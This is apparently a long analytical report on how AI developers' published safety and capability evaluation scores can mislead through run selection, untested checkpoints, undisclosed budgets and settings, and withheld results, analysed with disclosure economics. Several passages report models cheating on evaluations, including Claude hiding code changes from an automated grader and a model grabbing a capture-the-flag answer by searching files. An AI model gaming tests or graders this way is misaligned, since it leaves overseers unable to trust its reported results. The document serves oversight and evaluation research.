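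Meta's top-scoring entry was not the model that people could download. The leaderboard's operator said in a statement that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The operator also added the downloadable version to the site so that people could vote on it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said of the Llama 4 results that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks" (recounted in *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft, 2026). With such selection, every score in a table can be accurate even though no single model achieved them all.

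The operator has since tightened some of its rules. In its reply, it promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had been cast. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) goes further and applies a "preliminary" label to any model that its developer first tested anonymously. Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck because they are cast after the choice and can't affect it. If the site keeps the old votes in the average, an 11-point bias will halve once the model has as many new votes as old ones. For models that appear on the site shortly before their public release, the provider must also confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.

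Arena still lets companies test multiple private variants and sends them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and suggested limiting each provider to about three variants at a time. Leaderboard readers still can't see how many variants a company tried before choosing one.

### When the flattering score is the low one

A company wants the highest score on a leaderboard, but the lowest when it is trying to show that its model is below a capability threshold. Choosing among runs then makes the model look safer than it is. The calculation is otherwise the same, so if luck could raise Heron's score to 51% in an advertisement, a safety report could show a score as low as 29%.

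Real differences between variants matter much more for a safety claim than for a leaderboard claim. A company that wins a leaderboard with its best variant has good reason to release that one. A company that reports its weakest variant on a hacking test has no such reason, since customers will generally want the strongest. Suppose the true success rates of ten Heron variants are spread around 40% with a standard deviation of five points, and the developer tests each one enough that luck hardly affects the scores. On average, the weakest will score about 32% and the strongest about 48%. If the developer publishes the weakest variant's score and releases the strongest variant, readers will underestimate the released model's success rate by about 16 points, and retesting the weakest variant won't reveal the error.

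Fresh data are also much harder to get for a developer's private tests of a model's weapons-related capabilities. Thousands of members of the public keep voting on a chatbot after its release, but these tests get no such check, so a lucky low score may stand for as long as the model is in use.

This kind of selection does not require bad intentions, because staff might sincerely regard a rerun as a check on quality. They may suspect a fault when a model scores unexpectedly high on a test of dangerous capabilities and run it again, but report a low score without a second run. Suppose Heron's developer allows one rerun if the first score is 35% or higher, and then reports the lower of the two. If the runs are independent, the chance of a reassuring result rises from 24% to 42%.

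A cautious developer could report the highest of the ten runs instead. This would exaggerate Heron's ability by almost 11 points on average, and might lead to safeguards that the model didn't need, but the error would be on the safe side. Reporting all ten would be better still, because their average has a standard error of only 2.2 points if they are independent. (Giving the model several attempts at each task is a different matter, since it changes the ability that the test measures.)

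### Scores from an earlier checkpoint

A developer may also publish results from a version of the model that it never released, because training continued after the tests. In its system card for the reasoning model o1, OpenAI (2024) listed a near-final checkpoint and the version it released on 5 December 2024. It used the released version for tests such as whether the model would produce prohibited content. But it ran its preparedness evaluations, which test for severe risks, on the earlier checkpoint, and outside experts also red-teamed that checkpoint. The preparedness results mattered because OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk was no higher than "medium" with safeguards in place.

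OpenAI said the later changes improved how well the model followed instructions and kept to a required format. It described them as small additions to the same underlying model and judged that the earlier results still applied. This argument is reasonable for tests of knowledge, since a little extra training of that kind is unlikely to teach a model much virology. It is weaker for tasks that require using tools over many steps, where a misread instruction or a badly formatted command can turn a success into a failure.

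*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a reply from an OpenAI employee known as Roon to comments about the low preparedness scores. Roon said that the tested checkpoint was worse at following instructions than the released model, and that these evaluations were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. But an underestimate does the most harm when a test is used to certify safety. The evidence suggests that the published scores were too low for the released model, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much without results for both checkpoints on the same tests.

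Testing an earlier checkpoint can make a model look safer or more dangerous. The checkpoint may score higher than the released model on a weapons test if, like the helpful-only variant used for some of Mythos 5.1's biology scores, it hasn't been trained to refuse. Readers need to know which version the developer tested and how it differs from the released one.

Which version of a model gets tested varies, sometimes within one company. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives results only from a "near-final release checkpoint". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, records that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ran their final rounds of biological tests on the released versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It has no such note for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4, but those companies may still have tested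 the released versions.

By April 2026, xAI was reporting results from the final version by default. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says that outside evaluators received an early snapshot to test whether the model refused harmful requests. If their findings differ from xAI's, the cause could be the evaluators' methods or the later training, and only another test on the released version could determine which.

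## What can be inferred when the test settings are chosen or hidden?

Even a developer that tests the released model and reports every run has to choose the test settings. When readers don't know the settings, they can learn more from a success than from a failure. A model that solves a task can do it under at least some settings, whereas one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time.

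### Successes, failures and false successes

Suppose Heron solves a hacking task at a rate of p(s) when its developer tests it with settings s. For misuse, the rate that matters is the highest one among all the settings an attacker could use:

p* = max p(s).

If the attacker can use the developer's settings, p* is at least p(s). Apart from sampling error, the measured rate is therefore a lower bound on what the attacker could achieve, but not an upper bound.

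Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, reported that the model failed all four of the company's network-hacking challenges, with 30 attempts at each. But when Anthropic connected it to Incalmo, software that handles the low-level details of an attack, the model stole all the target data from two of three simulated networks, with five attempts at each. The tasks were different, so the software may not fully explain the better results. Still, anyone who saw only the four failures would have had a poor idea of what the model could do with the right tools.

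A success sets a lower bound on capability only if it is genuine, and it may not be if the model saw the answers in training. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that some newer models may have seen answers to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because the problems the study used are public.

Models also cheat, and a grader that misses the cheating will record a success. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a program to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got one flag by searching the file system instead of exploiting the intended flaw. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples of models cheating on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. More recently, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from an automated grader during training so that its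 work would pass.

Faulty scoring can produce false successes and false failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a median score of 70.2% on a task that involved removing near-duplicate entries from a file, but returning the file unchanged would score about 67%. Grading errors had the opposite effect on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce scientific results, by marking successes as failures. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with different agent software, especially after a few grading errors were corrected.

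Developers can catch many of these problems by reading the logs. For Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), staff looked at how the best run on an AI research test achieved its score and used AI to search for obvious cheating, but found none. Checks like these make a success more convincing.

### One attempt or ten

If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, it fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of at least one success is therefore

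1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a probability p = 0.15 of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k = 10 attempts is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. A developer could correctly report either 15% or 80% as the model's success rate, depending on whether the rate is per attempt or per set of 10 attempts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate close to this on METR's duplicate-removal task, where four of its 30 attempts (13%) passed. Anthropic had set a 20% threshold for ruling out the ability to do software tasks that take people two to eight hours, and reported that the model was close to the threshold but below it. That is a fair description, though a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would pass four times or fewer in about a quarter of 30-attempt tests. If Anthropic had grouped the attempts in tens and counted a group as a success when any attempt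 in it passed, the expected rate would have been about 76%.

The formula usually overstates the benefit of extra attempts, because a model that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. Suppose Heron's 15% is an average over 100 tasks. If Heron has a 15% chance of solving each task, it will solve about 80 of them when given ten attempts at each. If it always solves 15 tasks and never solves the other 85, it will solve only 15 in ten attempts. Any other mix of easy and hard tasks gives a result between 15 and 80, provided repeated attempts at the same task are independent.

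McFadyen and colleagues found results much nearer the lower end. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, models solved an average of 67.3% in one long run. When the researchers split the same computing budget among ten shorter runs, the models solved 70.1% of the problems in at least one run. Even if the smaller budget had cut each run's success rate to 20%, ten independent runs would have solved 89% of the problems if all were equally hard.

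Models also repeat themselves within a run. The researchers let them submit multiple answers, and on three of the benchmarks at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, while few ended because it ran out of budget.

A long series of failures can be misleading. A model that solves a task one time in 20 has about a 21% chance of failing 30 independent attempts in a row, but someone who ran it 100 times would almost certainly see it succeed at least once.

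That success is useful only if the attacker can recognise it. A hacker can quickly test whether an exploit works and discard 99 failures, but somebody following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose months before discovering the fault. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 percentage points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, but by only nine points when they did not. Scores from many attempts are therefore more relevant to cyberattacks than to biology.

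### Testers who got different scores

Results on RE-Bench show how much a score can depend on who runs the test. METR created the benchmark, which has seven tasks in AI research engineering. A score of 0 matches the solution given to the model at the start, and 1 matches an expert's. Anthropic ran four of the tasks and got an average of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 0.21 for the previous version of Sonnet. METR had earlier got 0.51 for that previous version on the same four tasks, which differs from Anthropic's score by about ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models differ from each other.

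Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because their infrastructure differed. The number of attempts may also have contributed to the difference in scores, since METR counts the best of several. But Anthropic used its own figure to describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet as well below human performance, while METR had already measured an older model at about halfway between the starting solution and the expert's.

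Google's score changed even more, although the model stayed the same. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on five of the seven tasks. In May 2025 it recalculated the score using METR's method and got 0.73. In the updated card, Google still described the model as achieving roughly 10–30% of expert performance on average and concluded that it had not reached Google's thresholds for AI research.

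Google's conclusion may well have been right, because it relied on the model's median performance, and crediting the best attempts does not change the median. The updated score is better evidence of what a user could get by running the model several times and keeping the best result. Either score would have badly misled a reader comparing companies, because the companies had used different tasks and methods. Gemini appeared weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the recalculation and three times as good afterwards.

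In an older example, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark, tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The released model differed from the announced one, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each difference had contributed to the gap. In its tests that spring, Epoch typically limited a model to 100,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. By November its usual limit was a million.

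### How the computing budget changes the score

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested such limits directly. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks, and let the models summarise earlier work when their context windows filled up. Each model made five attempts at each task with feedback and five without. The researchers then calculated the share of runs that had succeeded within 100,000 tokens, a million, and so on, which gave a curve for each model instead of a single score.

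| Benchmark | Upper end of usual budget | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

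The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models gained almost nothing even from hundreds of times as many tokens. HealthBench offers few ways for a model to check its work, whereas a model writing code can run it and try again. The gains on the first two benchmarks also varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath result depends on only 12 problems.

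The study also used AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit, but the threshold for this was low. The researchers counted a model as still improving if its success rate was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so with 355 runs per model, two late successes would be enough.

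*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average 50-million-token run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, so a criminal group could easily afford them.

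Tight token limits reduce measured capability most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models need thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. A fixed limit therefore stops models on the longest tasks first, and serious cyberattacks tend to be long. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

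The budget also affects how advanced the best models appear. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it seems to rely on extrapolation, as AISI has said elsewhere that the longest task in its set takes 12 hours. Still, a safety report based on the smaller budget would make the models look much less dangerous.

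More computing power doesn't improve results indefinitely. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in tests of seven models released up to February 2026, but when McFadyen and colleagues looked at five models on the corporate network attack, two levelled off within the tested range. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the much stronger Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. Because a plateau can mean either that a model has reached its limit or that few steps remain, readers also need to know how many steps the model completed.

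### Tests that are too easy to set a ceiling

A tester who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability can give it tasks easier than those the ability would make possible. If the model fails them despite a serious effort to help it succeed, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. If it passes them all, the test provides no upper bound on what it can do.

In June 2026, METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. The model did too well for that, solving some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR (2026) concluded that it could not set an upper bound with these tasks and would need to develop harder ones.

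METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it had focused on poor measures of success. Its results also fitted the general trend in capabilities, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence supporting this conclusion. These are sensible grounds for an expert judgement, but they do not establish a measured limit. METR acknowledged this and said that a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information from the developer.

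AISI had a similar problem with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both succeeded almost every time on the longest of its short hacking tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could say little about how well they would do on longer ones. RE-Bench is also nearly too easy to measure further improvement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which converts METR's logs into passes and failures, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 0.97.

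The asymmetry between success and failure therefore gets worse as models improve. Each new success can raise the lower bound on a model's capabilities, but setting an upper bound requires new tests that are hard and expensive to build. A report that lists only tests its model passed could still support a reassuring conclusion, but only on grounds other than the scores.

### Before and after safeguards

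Another setting is whether the model's safeguards were on. A test without them estimates what an attacker could do after bypassing them, while a test with them shows how readily the public product helps with dangerous requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish both results.

Attackers can remove or avoid safeguards by rewording requests, training the model further or stealing its weights. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can do the further training, so the test result without safeguards is much more important than the result with them. Both results are lower bounds on the harm an attacker could cause, because testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability and can't try every way of getting past its refusals.

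Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI describe what the two results imply together. A model that lacks a dangerous ability and refuses dangerous requests is probably safe to release, even for download. A model that lacks the ability but readily complies may be safe for now, but its developer needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable successor. A model that has the ability but refuses may be safe as an online service if the refusals hold and nobody steals the weights. A model that has the ability and complies needs stronger safeguards before any release.

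They illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions related to weapons but mild enough that the models rarely refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models with 10–15%.

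On the knowledge test alone, o1 and GPT-4o looked equally worrying, and on the refusal test alone, o1 looked as safe as Gemini. The example supports publishing both results, but it isn't a good measure of the danger from these models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a poor proxy for the ability to help with a weapon, and 39 requests is a small sample. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen et al., 2025) acknowledges that its dividing lines of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance are arbitrary. Low compliance rates are also less reassuring when an attacker can ask again.

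A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to help with a weapon or because it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues accept that either argument may be enough for a particular model, but they want results on both for planning, since safeguards can fail and later models will be more capable. Weakness is also the stronger protection, because it remains even if the weights leak, while refusals work only until somebody finds a way around them.

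One survey of reports up to early 2025 found that only OpenAI's report on o1 gave both kinds of result in detail. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining the term, and Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta said it had detected no meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, but didn't make clear which version it had tested, so readers can't judge the model's ability from the statement.

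### How much the stated settings allow a reader to infer

Readers can infer the most when a report states the model version, safeguards, tools, budget, number of attempts and scoring rule. They can then compare the test conditions with the resources a real attacker could have. A curve of success against budget also shows whether the model's results had stopped improving as the budget grew. A low, flat curve is decent evidence that more computing power alone would not help, though better tools or prompts still might. Readers can treat the score as a ceiling only if they assume that nobody will find much better settings while the model is in use, which could be many years for a model that anyone can download.

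When a report omits some settings, a reader can often work out a range of possible scores. Suppose Heron's report gives a score of 15% without saying whether the model had one attempt at each task or ten. If it had one, then by the earlier reasoning it would solve between 15% and 80% of the tasks with ten. If the 15% already counts the best of ten, the success rate for a single attempt is between 1.6% and 15%. No similar calculation works for missing tools or an unstated token limit, because their effects vary so much from task to task.

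Comparisons between models in the same report can still be useful if the developer tested them in the same way. A higher score for the new model suggests that it is more capable, but a small token budget may understate the difference. AISI found that when it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking tasks that one recent model could complete with 80% success rose from about 40 minutes to four hours. Older models gained less.

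When a report doesn't state its test settings, its reassuring results alone are very weak evidence of low risk. Every model fails under some settings, such as a limit of one token, so a failure is informative only if readers trust that the developer seriously tried to get the model to succeed. An alarming result is still evidence of the ability if the success was genuine, but readers can't tell how cheaply or reliably an attacker could repeat it.

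Published benchmark results often omit test settings. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the five general benchmarks in their study, including papers, leaderboards, model reports and launch announcements. Of the 61, 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not report the number of separate runs per task. None of the benchmarks tests weapons or hacking capabilities, where developers have additional reasons to keep their methods private.

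## What should a reader conclude when a result is absent?

A reader who finds no virology score in Heron's model report could assume the worst, or could assume that nobody ran the test. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. In their models, a missing result is stronger evidence of a bad one when readers are more confident that the developer has the result, could publish it without expense or other burdens, and wants its model to look safe. For AI developers, at least one of these conditions often doesn't hold, so a missing result usually justifies some suspicion but seldom assuming the worst.

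### Why silence can be as bad as the worst result

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing or say something vague, but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and got a better price. If the seller promises nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, and so does best to state the exact number.

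The same reasoning works for a group of developers. Suppose each has tested its model and got a safety score between 0 and 1, where higher means safer and every score is equally likely. Each developer wants readers to think its model is safe. If nobody publishes, readers expect a score of 0.5 from everyone, so developers with more than 0.5 gain by publishing. Once they publish, only scores up to 0.5 remain hidden, so readers expect 0.25 from a silent developer. Developers with more than 0.25 then publish too, which lowers the expectation to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

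Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with an argument about averages. A salesman may hide any of his data about a product but may not alter it. Because he can always show everything, he never has to accept an estimate lower than his data justify. If some salesmen got a higher estimate by hiding data, buyers' estimates would be too high on average. Buyers who understand the salesman's motives don't make that mistake, so no salesman gains by hiding anything. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

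In Grossman's model, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, even when there is only one seller and the buyers will never deal with that seller again. If AI testing met his assumptions, outsiders could rely on laws against fraud and their own scepticism.

Leading Chinese companies have published no safety results for most of their models, and Meta did not publish its Llama 4 results after announcing that it had run the tests. These cases contradict the theory that readers assume the worst about missing results, which gives developers good reason to publish anything better than the worst. At least one of the theory's assumptions must be wrong in cases like these.

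The apple argument is still useful for reading vague statements. Anthropic withheld its internal measures of how much AI is speeding up its research, but said that they show no sustained doubling of the pace. A reader following Grossman would assume that the speed-up falls just short of that. This assumption is too harsh if the company had other reasons to be vague, but the statement doesn't rule it out. Similarly, if a developer writes only that its model stayed below a threshold, the model may have been anywhere from one task to forty tasks short.

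A missing result is less suspicious when outsiders would have had trouble verifying it. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's unverifiable claim to be the best in the world. A score on a public mathematics test is like the diamond's weight, because outsiders can run the model themselves. A score on a private set of weapons questions is closer to the doctor's claim. If readers would not believe a reassuring score anyway, the developer gains little by publishing it.

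Grossman suggests that when buyers can't check quality, a seller can offer a full warranty against breakdown, and buyers should distrust any seller who offers less. This works for cars. An AI developer could likewise accept liability for harm its model causes, but that promise would be weak evidence of safety, because the damage from a biological attack could far exceed what any company can pay.

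### When there may be no result to publish

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings, such as earnings forecasts. In his model, outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

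The safety scores show how this stops the unravelling. Let p be the chance that a developer has a score, and let t be the cutoff below which developers withhold it. A silent developer may have no score, which happens with probability 1 − p, and then the best guess about its model is the overall average of 1/2. Or it may have a score below t, which happens with probability pt, and such scores average t/2. The expected score of a silent developer's model is therefore

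E(score | silence) = [(1 − p)(1/2) + pt(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + pt].

A developer with a higher score than this gains by publishing, and one with a lower score gains by staying silent. At the cutoff the two choices are equally good, so t must equal the expected score given silence. Substituting t for the left-hand side and rearranging gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0,

which has the positive solution

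t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If p is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.707/1.707, or about 0.41. At 0.9 it falls to about 0.24.

| Chance that the developer has a result | Scores withheld | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result | Chance that its model's score is, or would be, below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.49 | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | below 0.41 | 29% | 14% |
| 90% | below 0.24 | 68% | 32% |
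| 99% | below 0.09 | 90% | 91% |

The last column matters most for severe harm. Before readers know whether a developer will publish, its model has a 10% chance of scoring below 0.1. Silence raises that chance only slightly if half of developers have a result, but roughly triples it if 90% do. Readers should assume the worst, as Grossman's buyers do, only when they are almost certain that a result exists.

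When a result is absent, readers also underestimate, on average, the models of developers who have nothing to hide. When p is 0.5, models that were never tested would score 0.5 on average, but readers who see no result estimate 0.41. The hidden scores average 0.21, so readers overestimate the models of developers who hide their results.

The right value of p depends on the test. If a test is cheap and automated, and the company reported it for its previous model, then p is probably close to 1 unless the company says it has retired the test, as Anthropic did with CyberGym. An uplift trial needs many human participants and a lot of time, so a report without one is much less suspicious. For most of the Chinese models without published results, p is hard to guess.

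Evidence that a test took place is therefore valuable even without the score. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that the cutoff falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. Readers might learn that a test took place from a former employee, from a policy that requires the test before release, or from the developer itself. In Meta's case p was already 1 because the company had said that it ran the tests, so doubt about whether results existed can't explain its silence.

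Bad news from outside can also prompt a developer to publish a result it had been withholding. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) considers managers who wait until investors have learned bad news, then reveal that it is not as bad as feared. Such managers had probably been withholding the information. In the safety-score example with p at 0.5, a developer with a score of 0.3 stays silent. If an outside tester then proves that the model's score can't be above 0.4, the cutoff for publishing falls in proportion, to about 0.17, and the developer now gains by publishing its 0.3. The inference that a result was withheld is weaker for AI than for company accounts, because a developer can often run a new test within days, so a reader would need to know when the test took place.

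### Trimming a large set of results

A developer usually has many results and can choose which to publish. Milgrom looked at a simple version of this problem in which buyers can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman shows the best k, and buyers assume each of the others is no better than the worst one they have seen. Someone who knows Heron's developer ran ten tests and published three can reason the same way. However, Milgrom's buyers know N, and he left aside the case in which they don't.

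*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) studies a sender who can delete observations from a large data set but can't invent them, and a reader who doesn't know how many there were at the start. Gao shows that a sender with bad data benefits from deleting observations until the rest look exactly like the full data of a sender with better data.

Gao's example is an algorithm that forecasts rain. A good algorithm correctly predicts a dry day in 60% of all its forecasts and a bad one in only 40%, mainly because the bad one often predicts rain that never comes. A developer with 1,500 forecasts from the bad algorithm has 600 correct dry ones. The developer can keep those 600, delete 500 of the other 900 in the right proportions, and submit 1,000 forecasts that match a good algorithm's record and still include 200 wrong ones. The presence of failures therefore does not prove that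 a record is complete, though it may make the record look candid.

The amount of data needed for this trick depends on how different the two kinds of record are. If f(d) is the share of observations with outcome d, a sender with bad data needs

r = max f_good(d) / f_bad(d)

times as much data as the good sender it imitates, where the maximum is over all possible outcomes. The rain example has a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

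Hacking tests work the same way. Suppose Heron succeeds in 40% of attempts at a task and a harmless model would succeed in 10%. Heron's developer makes 750 attempts and gets 300 successes and 450 failures. If it deletes 250 successes, the remaining 500 attempts have a success rate of 10%. The ratio of attempts made to attempts published is 0.9/0.6, again 1.5. If Heron succeeded 90% of the time and the harmless model 1%, the developer would have to collect nearly ten times as much data as it published, so large differences are much harder to hide.

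When readers allow for withheld data, honest senders with little data suffer. In one version of the rain example, the reader starts out thinking that the algorithm is equally likely to be good or bad. A sender can hold any amount of data up to some maximum, and half the maximum is the most likely amount. Suppose the submitted data matches a good algorithm's record. If the sender submits more than two-thirds of the maximum, the reader can be certain that the algorithm is good, because a sender with a bad one could not have had enough data to trim. If the submission is half the maximum, the reader should be 57% confident. If it is less than a third, confidence falls to 31%, so a small developer with a good algorithm can publish everything it has and leave readers more doubtful than before they saw any data.

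A sender with a bad algorithm and plenty of data gets more trust than it deserves. Gao points out that nobody can tell from the published data alone that a sender has trimmed it. Readers need some idea of how much data there should be, and the problem disappears as they become sure of the amount.

For some AI tests, readers can be fairly sure that no individual trials were left out. Anthropic's Firefox test always has 250 trials, so readers would notice if the company reported 180. But they couldn't tell from the number of trials whether the developer ran the whole test four times and reported only one run, or ran three similar tests and dropped two.

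### Extra tests after a public one

A developer can promise in advance to publish a particular test, perhaps one run by an outside evaluator. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, ask whether such a promise is enough when the party making it can also run experiments in private and publish only the ones it likes. Their motivating case is medicine, where drug companies register some trials in advance and must report them, but also run later trials without registering them. Companies are legally required to report those too, but often don't do so on time. Dai and colleagues cite a count of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019, of which only 40.9% met the one-year deadline.

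Their main example can be restated as a decision about releasing a model. Suppose a regulator will block Heron if the chance that it is safe is below one-third, allow a limited release if the chance is between one-third and two-thirds, and allow a full release above that. The promised test leaves the chance at one-half, so Heron should get a limited release. But the developer may be able to run a second, decisive test in private. If the test shows that Heron is safe, the developer publishes the result and gets a full release. If it shows that Heron is dangerous, the developer says nothing and hopes to keep the limited release.

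A regulator who anticipates this will treat silence after the first test as evidence that Heron is dangerous. Let q be the chance that the developer could run the second test. The probability that Heron is safe and the developer is silent is (1 − q)/2, and the probability that Heron is dangerous and the developer is silent is 1/2. Given silence, the chance that Heron is safe is therefore (1 − q)/(2 − q). If q is 0.6, this is about 29%, and the regulator blocks the release. The regulator also blocks the release if the developer could not run a second test, even though its only test justified a limited release.

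This simplified version has one possible extra test, while Dai and colleagues allow any number. They show that the sender always does worse than if it could promise to run no extra experiments, provided that two conditions hold. The audience must be sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender could have run, and the sender must be able to gain from selective disclosure after the public experiment that would otherwise have served it best. The second condition would fail, for example, if the promised test had already made a full release certain, because the sender would have nothing left to gain and the audience would have no reason for suspicion.

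When the audience knows the maximum number of experiments the sender can run, the sender can run that many uninformative experiments and publish them all to prove that it had no capacity left for a secret one. If the audience is nearly certain of the number, the sender can still do almost as well as it would with a binding promise.

AI developers can rarely use this remedy, because most of their tests are so cheap that outsiders can't set a useful upper limit on how many a large company might have run. Uplift trials are an exception. A company could hardly run twenty of them before a release without anyone noticing, so a published trial is less likely to be the best of many.

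In this theory, the sender bears the loss, and readers may even benefit. Dai and colleagues show that when the number of possible hidden experiments is unlimited, one stable outcome is for the sender to reveal the whole truth in its first, public experiment, because the audience would otherwise assume the worst. This is less encouraging for AI because no available test reveals the whole truth about a model's risk. The developer can reduce suspicion by promising a more thorough public test, but some room for selection will remain.

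### Are people sceptical enough?

These models all assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in laboratory experiments using a simple game in which a sender with private information chooses what to disclose and a receiver must then act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information.

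How much the senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Unravelling failed in the experiments partly because senders benefited from hiding bad news.

A small change to the safety-score example shows how much difference this can make. Assume that every developer has a result and everyone knows it. A share n of the audience takes silence at face value and estimates 0.5, while the rest correctly estimate t/2, the average of the hidden scores. If the developer cares about the average opinion, the cutoff solves

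t = n(1/2) + (1 − n)(t/2),

so t = n/(1 + n). If half the audience is naive, developers will hide every score below 0.33. Even if only a fifth is naive, they will hide scores below 0.17. This could explain why a company would announce that it had tested for dangerous capabilities and then withhold the results, since some readers will find the announcement reassuring in itself.

The finding about feedback is worrying for AI because readers of model reports seldom find out what a company withheld, so they have little chance to correct their mistakes. People in the experiments could learn from being told, round after round, what the sender had hidden. However, a laboratory game is very different from a model report, and a professional evaluator should be harder to fool than an average participant.

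### Security as a reason for silence

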